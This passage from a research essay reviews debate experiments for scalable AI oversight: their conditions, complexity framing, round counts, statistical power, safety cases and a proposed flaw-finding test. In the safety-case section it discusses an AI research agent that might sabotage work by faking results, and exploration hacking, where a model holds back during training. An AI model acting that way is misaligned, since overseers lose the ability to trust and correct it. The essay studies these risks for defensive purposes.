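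It is harder to tell whether the study of unfamiliar science met condition 1. Carro and colleagues argue that the cases that matter for oversight are those outside people's expertise. But anyone with a search engine could find out within minutes whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, so the participants lacked a fact more than an ability. The debaters also had to keep every argument consistent with a general position, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Carro and colleagues added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up agreeing with their opponents. The rule kept the two sides in disagreement, but it also prevented a tactic that had beaten honest debaters in the physics experiments.

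The 2026 mathematics experiment partly met condition 1, because the judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone. It came closest of the language-model experiments to meeting condition 5, but only when the critic had a word limit.

### Quotations as certificates

The reading tests get a "no" under condition 1 even though the judges could not answer without help, because that limit came from the experiment's rules. A 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and readers who took their time usually agreed with the answer key. Model judges also did best when they were simply given the article. Letting the judges read the text would have removed the need for a debate.

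The complexity classes help describe what the debaters in these experiments did, though this is an interpretation, not a result the experimenters report. A quotation that settles a question works like a certificate, the checkable solution to a problem in NP: there is a quotation *x* for which the judge's test *H*(*q*, *x*) returns "yes".

A genuine quotation can also mislead, as Pashkov's remark to the Cubans did until the honest debater quoted a later scene. So an answer is safe only if there is a quotation *x* such that, for every counter-quotation *y*, the judge still accepts the answer. This condition has the form of a Σ₂P problem, one level above NP. A further reply might add another level, but these debates didn't require a long chain of replies.

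Even the second level overstates the difficulty of these questions. In the example of the two circuits, Bob could name any of 2⁶⁰ settings, but a story offers far fewer choices. If a quotation can start at any of 5,000 words and run for up to 45 words, there are at most 225,000 quotations and about 50 billion pairs of them. The number of pairs grows only polynomially with the length of the story, so a computer that could run the judge's test could try them all. This makes the questions only as hard as a problem in P, although they have the form of a problem in Σ₂P.

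The programming debates come closer to a second-level problem, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. Debate's advantage in the reading tests weakened when the judge could see the passage, and Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

A hidden story could, however, count as a small model of a real limit on reading. Irving and colleagues always meant debate to cover questions too large to show a judge. Besides the ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, they mention a question about the whole internet: "What is the best article about cats?" They also suggested a game in which debaters could reveal only one word of a Wikipedia page. Debate Query Complexity likewise models a judge who reads a tiny part of the material.

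The reading tests are a fair model of a judge who can't read everything, but they leave out how the theory overcomes that limit. The theory holds debaters to claims about everything the judge skips, like Alice's counts of primes. Debaters in the reading tests mostly showed passages and didn't have to commit to claims about the rest of the story.

The size of the material also matters. A person looking at one pixel per second would need 317 years to see ten billion pixels, and no change in an experiment's rules would shorten that. A hidden text would test the theory if nobody could read all of it and the answer depended on the whole. One example is the question of how many of a million court judgments apply a certain rule. Two debaters who disagreed about the count could repeatedly split the collection in half, each time continuing with a half whose count they disputed, and in 20 rounds reach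 a single judgment that a person could read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models need as little reading as their theorem predicts. If they do, doubling the collection to two million judgments should add only one round.

### What additional rounds did

In the complexity argument, debate gets its full power only if its length can grow with the size of the question. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed picking questions on which people's unaided answers are biased and testing how the bias changes between debates of one, two and three steps. Later experimenters also compared shorter and longer debates, usually to find out how long the debates needed to be.

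| Study | What the experimenters compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Numbers of rounds, with a model as judge | Best after one or two |
| Kenton and colleagues in 2024 | One round and three | No significant difference |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | One turn and two | About equally good |
| Elasky and colleagues | The critic's opening alone and the full debate | No measurable difference |
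| Kenton and colleagues in 2026, stronger judge | Training with and without a rebuttal | No benefit |
| Kenton and colleagues in 2026, weakened judge | Training with and without a rebuttal | More accurate with one |
| Gould, Martin and colleagues | Selection with and without a rebuttal | Better on programs and ARC-AGI, worse on Lean proofs |

So extra rounds mostly made no difference to accuracy. This would count against the theory if those rounds had narrowed the dispute. In the debate about primes, the disputed range shrinks from 100 numbers to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and then 1. A judge with time to test three numbers gains nothing from the first four rounds but can settle the dispute after the fifth. Accuracy in such a debate should stay flat at first and then jump.

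In the experiments, later speeches answered earlier ones about the same claim. After three rounds, the judge still faced a question as large as the original and had more text to read. The exception, the weakened judge in the mathematics experiment, fits this account reasonably well, because that judge needed someone to answer false accusations, which is useful but does not make the question smaller.

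*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has some evidence that narrowing helps. In this method, two models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Judge accuracy rose by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. Because the models cooperated, we can't infer from this result whether narrowing would also work against a debater who wants to win with a lie. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether debate can break a vague judgement into local claims that a judge evaluates more reliably than the whole answer.

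### Few deep debates or many shallow ones

Irving and Barnes discussed the design of these experiments in June and July 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate. Irving wrote that the experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments, and that researchers had therefore done too little detailed work on it. An underpowered study would probably miss a real effect, usually because its sample is too small. Irving seems to have meant more than sample size, because he called for data sets built to probe for obfuscation.

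Barnes asked for well-trained, well-informed human judges who engage deeply with each question. She wanted experimenters to ask whether debate finds the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a significant margin takes many debates, which leaves little time or money for each one and makes them shallow. Irving agreed, and had told Pfau a few weeks earlier that this high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

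The arithmetic supports her. Suppose a method fails in 5% of debates. The chance that 59 debates include at least one failure is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose an experimenter wants to show that 84% accuracy with debate is better than 80% with consultancy, figures like those that Michael and colleagues found for human debaters and a GPT-4 adviser. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

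(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.04² ≈ 1,440 sessions.

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and stand for the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. If a judge spends an hour on each question, as the careful judges in the physics debates did, 59 debates take 59 hours and the comparison takes 2,880 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 76 GPT-4 consultancies.

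Fifty-nine debates can expose a failure, but they cannot rank two methods. If all 59 end correctly, the failure rate is probably below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 debates without an error. These figures hold only if failures turn up at random. A weakness that affects one question in a thousand would escape 299 debates about three times in four, yet a model in training could learn to steer debates towards it. The skilled deceivers Barnes called for in 2020 would look for such weaknesses on purpose.

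Her standard also needs questions with reliable answers. On the stories that Michael and colleagues used, faulty or ambiguous questions limited even a perfect judge to an estimated 92.5%, so no method could have shown 95% reliability. A high score is informative only if the judge would have done badly alone, so the physics team chose questions that attentive judges often got wrong.

Researchers who run simpler tests can reasonably reply that these tests check prerequisites. Elasky and colleagues call their question a "narrower prerequisite" of the safety argument. They ask whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate verdict than consultancy does where the answers can be checked. If a critic could not help a judge reject a program by naming an input that breaks it, debate would be unlikely to work for arguments with a thousand steps. The prerequisite failed for two of their five pairs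 of models, and the experiment was simple enough to suggest why, which a long physics debate with an unclear outcome would probably not have done.

But meeting the prerequisite does not settle the harder question of obfuscation. Elasky and colleagues set obfuscation aside partly because they take the analysis of it to assume a single argument and a single rebuttal, but Barnes and Christiano's examples were trees with many levels. A debate format with no branches to choose from avoids the problem, so it cannot be used to measure how common the problem is.

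### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent would work in an isolated data centre on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. Experiments could help supply the evidence needed for each of the sketch's four claims.

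The first claim is that training has brought the model close to the best play. A reward that levels off is weak evidence for this, because a model might avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward does not drop much, she was probably not holding back. Kenton and colleagues matched the players against each other's earlier and later versions in 2026, but they were looking for ordinary improvement, which is easier to detect.

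The second claim is that debaters who play well will give mostly correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every branch of the argument and asks a judge about each end point. For the claim to hold, this procedure must usually reach the correct answer, and debate must give nearly the same answers as the procedure. Trial debates in mathematics could show how often people judge end points correctly, and a separate comparison could show whether a model trained to imitate those people makes the same judgements. Success in mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify. Buhl and colleagues also do not know how much systematic error would be acceptable, and they have no evidence yet that the arguments would be stable.

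The other two claims are that the error rate stays low during use and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and at most 1% of them are wrong. That allows about 100 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, so the setting can tolerate these only if sabotage requires clearly more than 100. This calculation needs an upper limit on the error rate. A long series of hard debates without a failure would begin to provide one, but a finding that debate beats consultancy by four points does not.

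Buhl and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that gains from debate had not carried over to tasks with little or no hidden information. Later results on code and puzzles do show such gains. They also objected that most experiments used QuALITY and simple protocols with little recursion, which is still true. They want to know whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, whether instability is a real problem, and whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium.

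*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers tend to write a safety case afterwards, to justify a finished system, while engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only in part to Buhl and colleagues, whose plan includes debate and retraining for as long as the agent is in use. But it suggests that one set of experiments before release would not be enough, because the error rate would need to be measured again whenever the model, its tasks or its judges changed.

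### A test with long arguments and known flaws

To test the theory's boldest claim, experimenters would need arguments that the judge is allowed to read but cannot finish, with flaws in known places. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material of this kind. Its five collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban. They contain correct and flawed solutions, and experts marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. The science collection has 382 usable solutions to very hard questions, and the programming collection has 1,266 items.

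Recchia and colleagues explain why a right-or-wrong verdict is not enough. Judges may become less accurate on harder questions because the debates are more difficult to follow, without favouring liars. Or the honest side may be losing its advantage, so both debaters turn to claims they cannot support. When the flaws are known, experimenters can tell these cases apart by checking whether a winning critic named the real error. In the experiment by Gould and colleagues, the critic that beat a wrong program with a wrong correction would count as a warning, not a success.

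The solutions are too short to use unchanged. Those with a label on every sentence are 10 to 13 sentences long, so a judge can read one in a minute. Experimenters would have to build longer arguments from checked steps and have someone other than the debaters insert a flaw in half of them. The other half must be sound, because otherwise a judge who called every long argument flawed would get a perfect score. The judge could open any step but would have only ten minutes. The debaters would halve the disputed part each round until one step remained.

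The plot should show how often the honest debater wins at each length. Suppose an argument contains one flaw, the judge never errs on a single step, and the honest critic picks the faulty half with the same probability every time.

| Steps in the argument | Rounds | Wins if the critic picks correctly 99% of the time | 90% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 96% | 66% | 6% |
| 128 | 7 | 93% | 48% | 0.8% |
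| 1,024 | 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 14 | 87% | 23% | 0.006% |

The curve is almost flat if debate works as the theory intends, but it falls steeply if the arguments are obfuscated and critics have to guess. For long arguments the gap is so wide that about a dozen debates at 1,024 steps could distinguish a critic who is right 99% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time. Running a few thorough debates, as Barnes prefers, would therefore sacrifice little statistical power here.

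A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. An argument of 1,024 sentences has perhaps 20,000 words, and a current language model can read all of it. The experimenters would first have to let each debater search for the flaw alone, with the same amount of computation as in the debate. If both find it, the debate tests only whether recursion saves the judge's time. The debate tests obfuscation only if neither can find the flaw, and many arguments assembled from textbook steps would not contain such a flaw. The factoring example does, and physics arguments by people who have practised making them might too.

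Judges will err on single steps too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses a person questioning one model, bases its guarantees on two rates that have to be supplied for each application: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Experimenters could estimate both by giving the final steps to other people without the debate. They would then know whether a falling curve was due to critics challenging the wrong steps or to judges misjudging the final ones.

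Planted flaws suit mathematics and programming better than research advice, where an answer can depend on taste. Pfau's textbook test, from the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, addresses research advice by asking whether a hidden proof uses a certain theorem. He intends this as a stand-in for questions such as which experiment to run next. Buhl and colleagues have the same worry about their research agent, since good research plans may be hard to defend step by step.

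The test as Pfau describes it still has an information gap, because a judge who could open the textbook would have the answer at once. If debaters could quote the proof, the test would become another reading test. Hiding the proof from the debaters too would fix this, because the judge would then see everything they see. The debaters would have to rely on what they had learned about how mathematicians usually write proofs, and the experimenters could still look up the answer. Stronger debaters should then win honestly only if they can turn their sense of what is natural into smaller claims that a less experienced reader can check.
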